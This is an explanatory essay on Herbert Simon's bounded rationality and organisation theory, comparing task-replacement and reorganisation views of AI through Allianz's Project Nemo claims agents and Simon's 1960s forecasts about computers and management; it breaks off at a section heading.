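# Herbert Simon's bounded rationality and the claim that AI reorganises cognition rather than replacing labour

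## What the dispute is about

Bounded rationality is choice by an agent whose knowledge, attention and computing power are too limited to find the best option. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist and economist who also helped to found artificial intelligence (AI), built a theory of organisations on this idea. He held that firms and government offices exist because no one person can notice, know and work out enough to run anything large, so people divide the decisions among themselves. AI systems now do part of the noticing and working out, and scholars disagree about the consequences. Economists who model automation usually treat AI as machinery that takes over tasks from workers. Some social scientists who start from Simon think AI's larger effect is to change who notices, judges and decides. Others who start from Simon expect AI to remove the limits that made organisations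 necessary.

### One insurance claim, described twice

In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for spoiled food. When storms cut the power, households file many of these small claims just when the claims department is busy with damaged houses. Nemo handles claims below 500 Australian dollars, and seven AI agents work on each one, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step work with limited human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large bodies of text to process and produce language and code.

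A planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent handles data security. A coverage agent checks that the policy pays for spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim, a fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then writes a summary and passes it to an employee, who decides whether to pay. All this takes less than five minutes from the moment the customer files. Customers used to wait four days or more for a settlement and now wait a day or a few hours. A later Allianz article, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, puts the old wait at around seven days, so the size of the gain is uncertain even on the insurer's own figures.

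An economist would probably describe Nemo by its tasks. A task is one unit of the work that goes into a product, such as checking a policy for cover, and in the economist's model either labour or a machine performs it. Clerks used to check the cover, the weather and the signs of fraud, calculate the payment and write up the file. Software now does those things, and a person still makes the payment decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a clerk spent forty minutes on each claim, thirty-five of them on the checks. Moving the checks to software would remove seven-eighths of the labour, and the department would need one clerk for every eight it had if claims did not grow. The economist would then ask how many hours the insurer saves, and whether cheaper claims handling creates enough other work to employ the clerks who are no longer needed. Allianz describes the saving as capacity that staff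 can spend on complex or emotionally sensitive cases.

Other parts of the group have announced cuts. Kahl (2026), in *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*, reported that Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance subsidiary, would cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs across Europe and had cited AI as a reason. A Reuters report in Business Recorder, citing an unnamed source, placed the cuts mainly in call centres. The unit employs 22,600 people, about 14,000 of whom handle enquiries and claims by phone, so the cuts would affect at most 8% of its staff. Neither report links the cuts to Nemo, which belongs to a different business on another continent. Wood (2026), in *Allianz Partners Australia charts growth strategy as Europe cuts 1,800 jobs*, reported that the Australian division of Allianz Partners said it had no plans to cut jobs.

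A student of organisations would describe Nemo by who sees which claim, who judges it and who answers for it. Before Nemo, a clerk opened the file, looked at the evidence and came to a view. Now the employee who approves a payment starts from a summary and a recommendation. Claims that the system would reject go to experienced handlers instead, so the same staff no longer handle both doubtful and plain claims. Managers have dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, and Allianz trains its employees to challenge the recommendations. Staff call the cyber agent "Jane's agent", after the security officer who oversaw the design of the governance process and whose precautions now apply to every spoilage claim as it arrives.

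Responsibility has moved less than attention. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, says that Nemo never automates a payout decision and that a claims professional always bears the final responsibility. The Australian employee responsible for a claim may know it mainly from a summary. Allianz's German pet insurance business, however, fully automated 49.7% of its claims in 2025 and sent people the cases about which the system was uncertain. The company is responsible for every claim, including those no employee handled.

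*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisational decisions, names three such changes: triage, where AI sorts incoming cases so that managers need not screen them all; the proposal of options that people would otherwise have to search for; and compression, where AI summarises a mass of material. Nemo performs triage and compression. It adds few options, since the insurer can do little with a spoilage claim except pay, reduce or refuse it. Both triage and compression determine what a human decision-maker sees, an effect that a count of the hours saved leaves out.

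The essay *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* quotes Simon's rule that a scientific description of an organisation should state, for each person, "what decisions that person makes, and the influences to which he is subject". He added that almost no decision in an organisation is the work of one individual, because its components come from many people through formal and informal channels. By Simon's rule, a list of automated tasks is an incomplete account of Nemo. But even a perfect map of who decides what would not show whether the department employs eighty people or ten.

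The training of new staff fits both descriptions. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* that postings for entry-level claims adjusters, who assess insurance claims, had fallen 50% since early 2024. That is a fall in demand for labour, although the figure alone does not show that AI caused it. It is also a problem of organisation, because Nemo sends its hard cases to experienced handlers, and if insurers stop hiring juniors, they stop producing such handlers. In Snape (2026), *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?*, the claims chief of the insurer MSIG USA is more hopeful, expecting technology to speed up adjusters' development greatly while the standard for getting an entry-level job rises.

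### What agents can do, and what counts as judgement

As of late 2026, AI agents carry out multi-step work, alone or in teams, without continuous human guidance. Nemo doesn't show the most that such agents can do, because its builders deliberately kept it narrow and had it running in under 100 days. Allianz is exploring similar systems for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage assessments. Mahroum (2026), in *The downside of monetising cognition*, argues that AI can already process and combine large amounts of information for a fraction of what companies pay analysts and advisers, but cannot yet define priorities, exercise judgement or navigate uncertainty. Much of the dispute depends on that limit, for which the column offers no test.

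The dispute also depends partly on what judgement means. Here it means deciding what matters, which goals to trade off and whether a result is good enough, as distinct from predicting or producing. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes a finer, four-way distinction. Prediction is about what is likely to be true, and evaluation is about how well a case meets some criterion. Organisational judgement is deciding which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation is the further step of deciding that those grounds are sufficient to commit the organisation.

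In Nemo, the fraud agent predicts, the coverage agent evaluates, and the employee who releases the money authorises. Somebody at the insurer also has to exercise judgement, long before any particular storm, by deciding how many false claims to tolerate in order to pay honest customers quickly. A system can produce millions of evaluations without settling that question. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* gives the example of software that checks that a document has all its required fields but does not establish that the evidence behind them is adequate.

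None of these definitions limits judgement to human beings. An AI system can propose how to weigh speed against fraud, and a firm can adopt the proposal without much thought. Whether such systems weigh goals well, and whether firms let them, are empirical questions. Defining judgement as the part that machines cannot do assumes the conclusion. Human approval does not settle the matter either. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cautions that such approval does not make an AI-assisted decision right.

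### Why two fields claim Simon

Simon took his first degree (1936) and his doctorate (1943) in political science at the University of Chicago, according to Sigma Xi's *Herbert A. Simon*. In the 1930s he worked for an association of city managers. He joined the business school of what became Carnegie Mellon University in 1949 and was professor of computer science and psychology there from 1965, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*.

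Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) made his name among students of organisations, and in 1978 he won the Nobel memorial prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978), credits him with replacing the all-knowing, profit-maximising entrepreneur of older theory with a number of cooperating decision-makers, who know too little to find the best alternative and accept a satisfactory one. Simon called this satisficing. The academy also conceded that his theories were less elegant than profit maximisation and less suited to analysing the economy as a whole. These weaknesses help explain why economists who study economy-wide employment and wages still seldom begin with Simon.

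Simon's second career, in AI, overlapped with his first. With Allen Newell he created the Logic Theory Machine (1956), one of the first AI programs, and the General Problem Solver (1957). The two men shared the 1975 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for contributions to AI, the psychology of human cognition and list processing, a technique for handling data in early AI programs (Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Herbert Alexander Simon*). In *Artificial intelligence*, Simon (1995) recalled that his group first called its work "complex information processing" and accepted the name "artificial intelligence" once others had established it. He also recalled that the field had several aims from the beginning, including understanding intelligence and building programs to supplement human intelligence in practical work, such as balancing an assembly line.

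Both the study of organisations and AI can claim Simon. He thought that people with limited capacities in a complicated world rely on outside arrangements to process information for them, and he counted markets, bureaucracies and computer programs among those arrangements. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes him describing business organisations and bureaucracies as "vast distributed computers". To a student of organisations, then, an LLM is a new arrangement of the same kind, and the thing to study is how it interacts with the existing ones.

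AI researchers interpret the same theory as advice for engineers. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) treats this limit as directly analogous to human bounded rationality and concludes that designers who want reliable results from many agents should focus more on the structure connecting them than on training each one. Nemo has such a structure, with separate agents for cover, weather and fraud and another to audit them. If the analogy holds, replacing people with agents does not end the need for organisation, because the agents have limits too. It is unclear how long the analogy will hold, because engineers can widen the context window.

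### The claim and its rivals

The reorganisation claim is that AI mainly changes how people and machines divide attention, knowledge and judgement, rather than removing workers. People defend a weak and a strong form of it. In the weak form, AI does both, and the reorganisation determines how large the effects are. For example, an insurer that installs Nemo gains a lot if it rebuilds its claims queue, but little if it leaves every claim in the old one. In the strong form, reorganisation is the main effect and replacement is secondary.

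The strong form could be defended against any evidence, because every replacement is also a reorganisation of some kind. Once software checks the weather record, the clerk who used to check it decides something different, and a determined defender could count each lost job as a redistribution of judgement. For the claim to have content, some finding must count against it. It would be false if firms that adopted AI shed many workers while the remaining workers saw the same cases and made the same decisions as before. The weak form would be false if two firms arranged their decisions very differently around the same AI system and still ended up with the same output, staffing and pay.

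Farrell and Shalizi come closest to the strong form of the claim in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call AI "a systematic means of reorganizing social relationships among human beings". But that definition is compatible with heavy job losses, so it does not by itself rank reorganisation above replacement.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo are the best-known developers of the task-replacement model, in which production is a set of tasks and automation moves some of them from labour to machines. Their approach need not conflict with Simon's. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) divides the subject between the two: research on tasks explains how technology shifts work between labour and capital, and organisational economics explains how firms arrange that work internally. Accepting this division means accepting something close to the weak form of the reorganisation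 claim.

Justin Bullock and colleagues represent the position that AI will remove the limits on human rationality. According to their critics Farrell and Shalizi, they expect AI that matches or exceeds human decision-making in every domain to largely solve the problems of limited human capacity that Simon identified, at some risk to individual liberty. On 15 October 2026, a seminar organised by the Korean Association for Policy Studies debated whether Simon's bounded rationality would end in 2054, as the lawyer Lee (2026) recounts in *'제한적 합리성'에 따른 정책결정은 여전히 유효한가* ("Is policymaking under 'bounded rationality' still valid?"). *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* takes a middle view, in which AI may relax some constraints but leave others in place, including those on setting objectives and weighing evidence.

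The positions part on three questions:

1. Do human attention and judgement stay scarce? If agents can notice and judge as well as an experienced claims handler, at little cost, Simon's reason for dividing decisions among people loses much of its force. If their output is one more thing for people to check, human attention becomes scarcer than before.
2. Where do decisions move inside firms? They could rise to managers with dashboards, fall to junior staff with expert advice on the screen, or pass to software that nobody consults until something goes wrong.
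3. What happens to jobs and pay? On the task-replacement view the answer depends chiefly on which tasks machines take over and which new ones appear for workers. On the reorganisation view it depends on how firms regroup the remaining work, and so on whether the employee who approves Nemo's payments holds a skilled post or a clerical one.

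## How Simon explains organisations by the limits of human thought

Simon's explanation of organisations begins with one person making a choice. He described that person in words in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and in mathematics in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The textbook "economic man" knows the options, has settled preferences and can calculate which option is best. The 1955 paper replaced him with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that real people have. Simon first used the phrase "bounded rationality" in *Models of Man* in 1957, according to Competition Policy International.

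### Stopping at good enough

The model has five elements:

- A is the set of all the options open to the chooser.
- C is the smaller set of options that the chooser actually considers.
- S is the set of possible outcomes.
- S(a) is the set of outcomes that might follow from a particular option a.
- V(s) is the payoff, the value that the chooser puts on an outcome s.

For every available option, a textbook optimiser multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and then picks the option with the highest total. To do this, the optimiser must foresee every possible outcome, put a number on each and rank any two consistently. Simon found no evidence that people do such calculations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than introspection suggests.

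Simon's chooser considers only the options in C, and V(s) is 1 if the outcome s is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. The aspiration level is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. Satisficing means searching C and taking the first option a for which V(s) = 1 for every outcome s in S(a).

The rule saves much work because the chooser needs information only about options that seem to lead to a satisfactory result. A chess player can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position and ignore the rest. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play eight moves a side from the middle of a game. When he tried his procedure on two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. He called this a rough estimate, and it measures the effort saved rather than the quality of the moves.

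Satisficing also works when goals have no common measure. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth. An optimiser needs that exchange rate, whereas a satisficer sets a minimum for each goal and accepts a job that meets them all. Simon pointed out that the same rule works for a group whose members want different things, if each member has a minimum.

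Such a search may turn up several satisfactory options or none. Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not. A persistent chooser may instead keep the same standard and look for more options. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds, they were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he had allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

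### Selling a house

Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller needs to decide what price to hold out for. This was Simon's answer to the obvious objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory.

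Suppose that one offer arrives on each of four days and is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. Refused buyers don't come back, and on the fourth day the seller must take whatever comes. In an appendix Simon proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals the price the seller can expect by refusing and choosing well from then on. The optimiser can therefore work backwards:

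1. On day 4 the average offer is $15,000, so on day 3 the seller should refuse anything lower.
2. On day 3 half the offers clear that price, and they average $17,000. The other half of the time the seller waits and gets $15,000 on average. Reaching day 3 is therefore worth $16,000, which becomes the acceptance price for day 2.
3. On day 2 there is a one-in-four chance of $18,000, and otherwise the seller can expect $16,000. That makes $16,500, the acceptance price for day 1.
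4. On day 1 the same reasoning gives an expected sale price of $16,875.

The table compares this seller with three who do no such calculation.

| Seller | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | $16,500 | $16,000 | $15,000 | any offer | $16,875 |
| Starts high, drops $2,000 a day | $18,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | any offer | $16,781 |
| Holds out for $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | any offer | $16,750 |
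| Takes the first offer | any offer | – | – | – | $15,000 |

With these numbers, the fixed standard of $15,000 costs the seller $125, less than 1% of the price, though a badly chosen standard costs more, as the last row shows. The optimiser had to know the chance of every offer on every remaining day. Simon thought most people behave more like the seller in the second row, who starts high, watches the offers and adjusts "without ever making probability calculations".

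Many economists have replied that satisficing is just optimisation by someone who counts the cost of searching. The house-sale example can be made to fit their view. If each day of waiting costs $500, the optimiser's best acceptance prices fall to $15,625, $15,250 and $14,500. The optimiser then takes any offer of $16,000 or $18,000 and refuses the lower ones, as the seller with the fixed standard does, so an observer could not tell from the two sales which seller had done the calculation.

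Simon anticipated this objection. He agreed that people could work out how long to keep searching if they knew, in money, both the payoffs and the cost of finding new options. But he answered that people generally don't know these costs and have no weights for comparing their different goals. A seller can't tell whether another week of enquiries would pay for itself without making more enquiries. Simon also conceded that the two views are compatible, since people may adjust their aspiration levels in a fairly rational way. The objection is therefore strongest for choices that recur. An insurer with thousands of spoilage claims can estimate what one more check costs and how much fraud it catches, but it has much less evidence for a one-off decision such as whether to enter a new country.

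The two kinds of seller also get different results when the market changes without their knowing it. Suppose every offer falls by $4,000. An optimiser who still uses the old probabilities refuses everything for three days and gets $11,000 on average. The seller who drops the price by $2,000 a day gets $11,750. Someone who knew the new probabilities could expect $12,875. A cleverer optimiser would revise the probabilities as low offers came in, but would need some idea of how housing markets change to do so.

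The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer emphasises this difference. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising when people know the probabilities, but a simple rule can do very well when they don't. He criticises later behavioural economists for keeping the optimum as the standard for everyone and turning the limits Simon had described into biases, or systematic errors. They can reply that people do make predictable and harmful errors, and that Simon never promised that shortcuts were good. Simon wrote in 1955 that people's approximations may not be the best even among those simple enough for them to use.

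If bounded rationality means bias, a firm should correct its employees' mistakes. But correction won't help much if each employee can know and work out only a little, and the firm then has to divide the work of deciding among them.

### How a firm shapes an employee's decision

Simon noticed that if everyone could optimise, most questions about a firm's internal structure would disappear. Full rationality would require "a complete, and unattainable, knowledge of the exact consequences of each choice", he wrote in a line that *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) quotes. He thought the economists' firm was little more than an entrepreneur choosing a price and a quantity. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he complained that the economists Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman had offered theories like his full autonomy, provided nobody claimed they were closely related to economics.

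Simon sets out his alternative in *Administrative Behavior*, whose fourth edition (1997) reprints the original chapters with his later commentaries. He describes an organisation as a pattern of communications and relations that gives its members much of their information and many of their goals. Firefighters put out the fire, and the fire chief affects the result only by influencing what they decide to do. People give up some of their freedom to decide because they gain from doing so. If ten people build a boat and each follows a separate plan, the boat will probably leak, and they would do better if they all followed the same mediocre design. Dividing up decisions also lets experts make the ones they understand, and lets a board or a legislature hold the staff to account.

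The basic unit of Simon's theory is the decision premise, a fact or value that a person takes as given when deciding. He compared a decision to a manufactured product, with premises as the parts. When a company decides to launch a product, for example, engineers supply premises about cost, marketing staff about likely buyers, and lawyers about patents, and somebody combines these premises into the decision.

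Before software such as Nemo, a claims handler had to decide whether to pay $300 for the contents of a freezer. Some of the premises for that decision were values supplied by the firm: pay honest customers quickly, and don't pay cheats. These values conflict. Simon observed that managers who never consciously weigh their goals against each other still give each one a weight through what they do. If a town's recreation department spends most of its money on athletics for teenage boys, it has given that aim a weight, whether or not its director meant to. Similarly, a claims department that pays within a day has in effect decided how much fraud it will tolerate.

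Other premises are facts, such as the terms of the policy and the hours when the power was off. The handler rarely checks these independently. Simon admitted that facts and values are not neatly separated in practical problems. A police force, for instance, treats catching criminals both as an end in itself and as a means of protecting the public.

Authority is the most familiar way of supplying premises. In Simon's definition, which he took largely from the telephone executive and management writer Chester Barnard, a subordinate accepts authority by following a superior's decision without examining its merits. The handler who is told to refer every claim above $500 to a supervisor simply does so. But this works only within what Simon called the zone of acceptance, the range of orders a person will follow without question. An order to reject valid claims might fall outside it, in which case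 the handler would refuse, stall or quit. Threats, habit, good leadership and a shared purpose can all widen the zone.

By this definition, a subordinate can also have authority over a superior. An executive who lets a secretary choose the filing cabinets, and accepts the choice without reviewing it, has accepted the secretary's authority. Simon was writing about people, but his definition applies easily to an employee who approves whatever a program recommends.

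Running a department by orders takes a lot of effort, since somebody has to give them. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* lists five mechanisms of influence from the book. One is standard practices, which settle recurring questions in advance; Simon later called such decisions programmed. If the rule is that a claim above $200 needs a photograph, handlers don't have to decide each time whether to ask for one. Training works, in Simon's phrase, "from the inside out". It gives handlers facts, approved solutions and a sense of what the firm values, so it replaces some of the orders and some of the checking. How much a firm can leave to its staff's discretion depends partly on how well it has trained them.

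People also become loyal to the unit they work in. They identify with it and judge options by the consequences for it. Simon thought this useful, because nobody can weigh every human value before each decision. A fire chief who was free to decide that parks matter more than fire engines would soon have no fire department. But loyal people judge badly when their unit's interests conflict with something outside it. Simon thought almost no department head could weigh the department's needs against those of other departments, and concluded that organisations need a separate budget office.

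Channels of communication determine which premises reach the handler. Headquarters tends to believe that sending out a bulletin has informed people, but Simon remarked that no plague had a higher death rate than such bulletins. Much of the important information starts at the bottom. The handler who has talked to forty customers today knows things about the storm that the director does not, and an organisation needs ways to get such facts to whoever is deciding.

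The most serious objection to Simon's account is that it leaves out people who want different things. According to *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, he assumed that members would work towards shared goals when he should have explained why they would. Simon admired the design of a British battleship after the First World War, to which he thought every kind of expert had contributed without obstruction from the lines of authority. The essay contrasts this with the Second World War, when the government scientist Frederick Lindemann interfered with Patrick Blackett's attempts to apply operations research, the mathematical study of military operations, to the hunt for submarines.

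Simon partly answered this objection. In his example of a shoe factory, the owner wants profit, the workers want wages and the customers want shoes. Making shoes is nobody's final aim except perhaps the customers', but it serves all three, and the factory survives as long as each party gets enough from it to stay. Simon also wrote about bureaus that fight over budgets, though he attributed the fighting more to loyalty than to ambition. His account of the factory explains why people join and stay, but it explains much less about what happens when two departments want different premises in the same decision, so the objection holds for those conflicts.

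Economists who studied conflict within firms explained firms by contracts. In their account, owners and employees want different things, and the firm uses pay and supervision to align their interests. Simon thought this improved on the older theory but said that rewards and penalties alone produce only minimal performance, because a firm needs employees who think about its goals when nobody is checking. He presented this as common knowledge and gave no measurements to support it. If the economists are even partly right, better thinking alone would not make firms unnecessary, since very clever people can still disagree about who gets what.

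*Perspective—Administrative Behavior* points to a different omission, the role of habit and emotion in organisations. Simon set these aside when his book broke with older traditions and prepared the ground for *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March. He did count habits and reflexes among the limits on a person's rationality, but he said less about how they keep an office running.

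### Who writes the summary

People who divide up a decision have to report to each other, but they cannot pass on everything they know. Instead, a person draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion, which the recipients then treat as a fact. *Organizations*, which Simon and March published in 1958, calls this uncertainty absorption.

Suppose an insurer wants to know how many of its storm claims are fraudulent. An analyst examines 200 of them and finds 5 that are certainly fraudulent and 9 that might be. Counting every doubtful claim as honest gives a fraud rate of 2.5%, and counting every one as fraudulent gives 7%. The analyst counts half of them and reports "about 5%". The claims manager's rule is to check every claim by hand if the rate is above 6%, so the department keeps paying quickly. The manager then tells the director that fraud is under control. Neither the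 manager nor the director knows about the nine doubtful claims or the analyst's choice about how to count them.

The manager formally made the decision, but the analyst determined it by choosing how to treat nine files, perhaps without knowing about the 6% rule. An analyst who knew the rule and disliked checking claims by hand could have got the desired result without stating anything false. This is why uncertainty absorption gives power to whoever writes the summary. The reader can accept or distrust the figure, but cannot correct it without going back to the files, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary.

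The author of the summary has less power when the manager has other sources, for example if two analysts report separately or the manager rereads twenty files a month. If the report gave the range from 2.5% to 7%, the manager would make the choice but would also have to spend time on it. No firm can abolish uncertainty absorption, because if everyone passed on all the evidence, the director would need to read as much as all the staff together. In Nemo, the audit agent that writes the summary is in the analyst's position, and the employee who approves the payment is in the manager's.

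### Why firms have departments

A summary does less harm when the reader has little need of the details. Simon described a system with this property in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then after a few hours the temperature is nearly even within each room, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at about one temperature. Once the temperature within each room is nearly even, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

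Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way. He thought departments resemble the rooms, since employees deal mostly with colleagues in their own department. A firm of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs, but if it is divided into ten departments of ten, only 450 of those pairs are within a department. If the ten heads also deal with each other, that adds 45. The firm can then run on 495 connections, a tenth of the total, provided the rest really are weak.

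The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, accepted that complex systems have hierarchies but doubted that proviso. He argued that connections across the hierarchy are often nonlinear, so a small one can have large effects that are hard to predict. At an insurer, for example, claims, call handling and the purchase of reinsurance (the cover that insurers buy for themselves) may have little to do with each other in an ordinary month but affect each other strongly in the week of a bad storm. Because a firm may be nearly decomposable on most days but not on the most important ones, near-decomposability needs to be checked in each firm.

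Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why hierarchies are so common. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, then joins ten of those into a watch. He has to complete 111 small assemblies (100, then 10, then 1), but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

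Let the chance of an interruption be 1% for each part added, and let E(k) be the expected number of steps, repeats included, to complete an assembly of k parts. Before adding the last part the watchmaker must have the other k − 1 in place. The last step then succeeds 99% of the time, and otherwise he starts again from nothing. So

E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / 0.99, with E(0) = 0,

which works out as E(k) = 100 × (1/0.99ᵏ − 1).

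For Tempus, E(1,000) is about 2,316,257 steps. For Hora, E(10) is about 10.57, and 111 such assemblies take about 1,174 steps. Hora is therefore about 1,973 times as fast.

Simon's own answer was about 4,000. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of notes for a computer engineering course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, corrects the calculation and credits Saltzer's colleague Nancy Lynch with spotting the mistake. Simon counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss when the telephone rings. But nine attempts in ten succeed, and each of those takes ten parts' work. The correction roughly halves Hora's advantage, but Simon's point still holds.

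The point depends much more on the interruptions. At a rate of 0.1% per part, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only one and a half times as fast. Without interruptions, Hora would be slower, taking 1,110 steps against 1,000, because joining the groups together is extra work. Saltzer lists other drawbacks of hierarchy that Simon's paper leaves out. A hierarchy can rule out something the system needs to do, it can be hard to adapt to new circumstances, and the right one can be hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. A firm has good reason to build its projects from parts that can stand alone if they often break off halfway, but if its work seldom fails, the extra work of joining the parts brings little benefit.

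## What Simon expected computers to do to management

In 1960 Simon addressed the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" in an essay for a book marking his business school's tenth anniversary. The essay supports both sides of today's dispute. Simon forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations, but he also expected firms to keep employing people, in a different mix of jobs. The economist Richard Langlois quotes the essay at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). The sociologist Daniel Bell, writing in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, noted that Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative.

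### Routine decisions and new ones

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon divided managers' decisions into two kinds. A programmed decision follows a known routine, as when a clerk reorders office supplies. A nonprogrammed decision has no routine, because the problem is new, hard to define or too important for standard treatment. Most decisions fall somewhere between the two. The distinction goes back to *Organizations*, where March and Simon, as Fiori (2011) explains in *Forms of Bounded Rationality*, argued that an organisation repeats its past behaviour in familiar situations. When something unforeseen happens, its members break the problem into smaller ones, use what they learn at each step to choose the next, and stop when they find a satisfactory answer.

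Computers were already making programmed decisions in 1960. Simon's radical claim was that they would also make non-programmed ones, by using heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing the best answer. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on AI and organisational decisions, describes how he hoped this would work. A program would turn an ill-structured problem into well-structured ones, each with a clear starting point, a clear goal and a known set of permitted moves. For example, the ill-structured problem "treat storm victims better" becomes well-structured once somebody restates it as paying nine in ten spoilage claims within a day, with the present staff and a fraud rate below 5%. Restating the problem takes most of the judgement, and Simon saw no reason in principle why a program could not do that too.

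Simon and Newell had already claimed in 1958 that computers would soon reach the core of a manager's work, "the exercise of judgment and intuition" (quoted in *The impact of computers of management*). The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, according to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor* (1958). Simon thought that intuition and deliberate reasoning were two extremes of the same information processing, so a machine that could do one could in principle do the other. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg (1977) began to question Simon's view of intuition in a review of *The New Science of Management Decision*.

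As Fiori points out, Simon considered computers boundedly rational, like people, so he did not expect them to find the best option every time. The chess program he began in the 1950s looked for satisfactory moves. *The New Science of Management Decision* compares a firm to a cake with three layers: physical work at the bottom, the programmed decisions that run the firm from day to day in the middle, and the nonprogrammed decisions that design and monitor the whole at the top. Simon expected this hierarchy to survive even if machines did more of the work in every layer, partly because a machine with finite power also gains from dividing a complex problem into nearly independent parts.

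### Why people would still have work

Simon wrote that the ability to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". He and Newell had already taken this view in RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), concluding that the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics as engineers solved the technical problems.

His argument used comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do what it is relatively best at, even if one of them is better at everything. Simon supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Suppose that a clerk can complete one ledger page or one letter an hour:

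| | Ledger pages per hour | Letters per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1 | 1 |
| Computer | 1,000 | 100 |

An office has 100 hours of clerks' time and one hour of computer time, and it needs 100 letters. If the computer writes the letters, the clerks can complete 100 ledger pages, but if the clerks write them, the computer can complete 1,000. The office gets ten times as much bookkeeping done by giving the letters to the clerks, even though the computer writes letters a hundred times as fast as they do. Simon concluded that such an office would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand staff.

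Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* attributes to Simon the conclusion that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. It adds that people will do the tasks that only people can do. The argument doesn't depend on such tasks existing, but it does depend on computer time being scarce. If an office can rent more computer time at $50 an hour, and a computer writes 100 letters an hour, each letter costs 50 cents. A clerk who writes one letter an hour can then earn no more than 50 cents an hour by writing letters. If the rent falls to $5, the limit falls to 5 cents. Comparative advantage shows that people have some useful work to do, but not that the work pays a living wage.

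Simon therefore needed a separate argument about pay. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), he argued that most of the gains would go to workers, because firms can build more machines but cannot build more workers. For example, if a product takes two hours of labour at $3 an hour and $2 of machine time, competition holds its price at $8. If a new machine costs $4 per unit and cuts the labour to half an hour, competition lowers the price to $5.50, and an hour's pay buys 45% more of the product. Firms would adopt the machine only if it lowered costs, so pay buys more whenever the wage and the price of machine time stay the same.

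The argument fails if machines are scarce. If owners could charge $6.50 for the new machine's time, the price would stay at $8 and they would take the whole gain. Wages could even fall if machines drove up the price of something people need, such as land or energy. The argument also requires workers to find other jobs at $3 an hour, since sales of this product would have to quadruple to employ them all. Bell thought this depended on total demand, which governments could support. He cited a federal survey of ten agencies where new data-processing machines affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines displaced only 1,600 of them, of whom 2% lost their jobs. But the agencies' need for staff was steady, and three years is a short test.

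The economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that demand could grow indefinitely. Simon had forecast an average family income of $28,000 in 2006. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes Heilbroner extending the same growth to $224,000 within a century and predicting that people's wants would reach a ceiling before then. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966 that people would find reasonable ways to spend the money. He added that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical change, so institutions, rather than technology, evidently determined employment.

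### The jobs Simon expected

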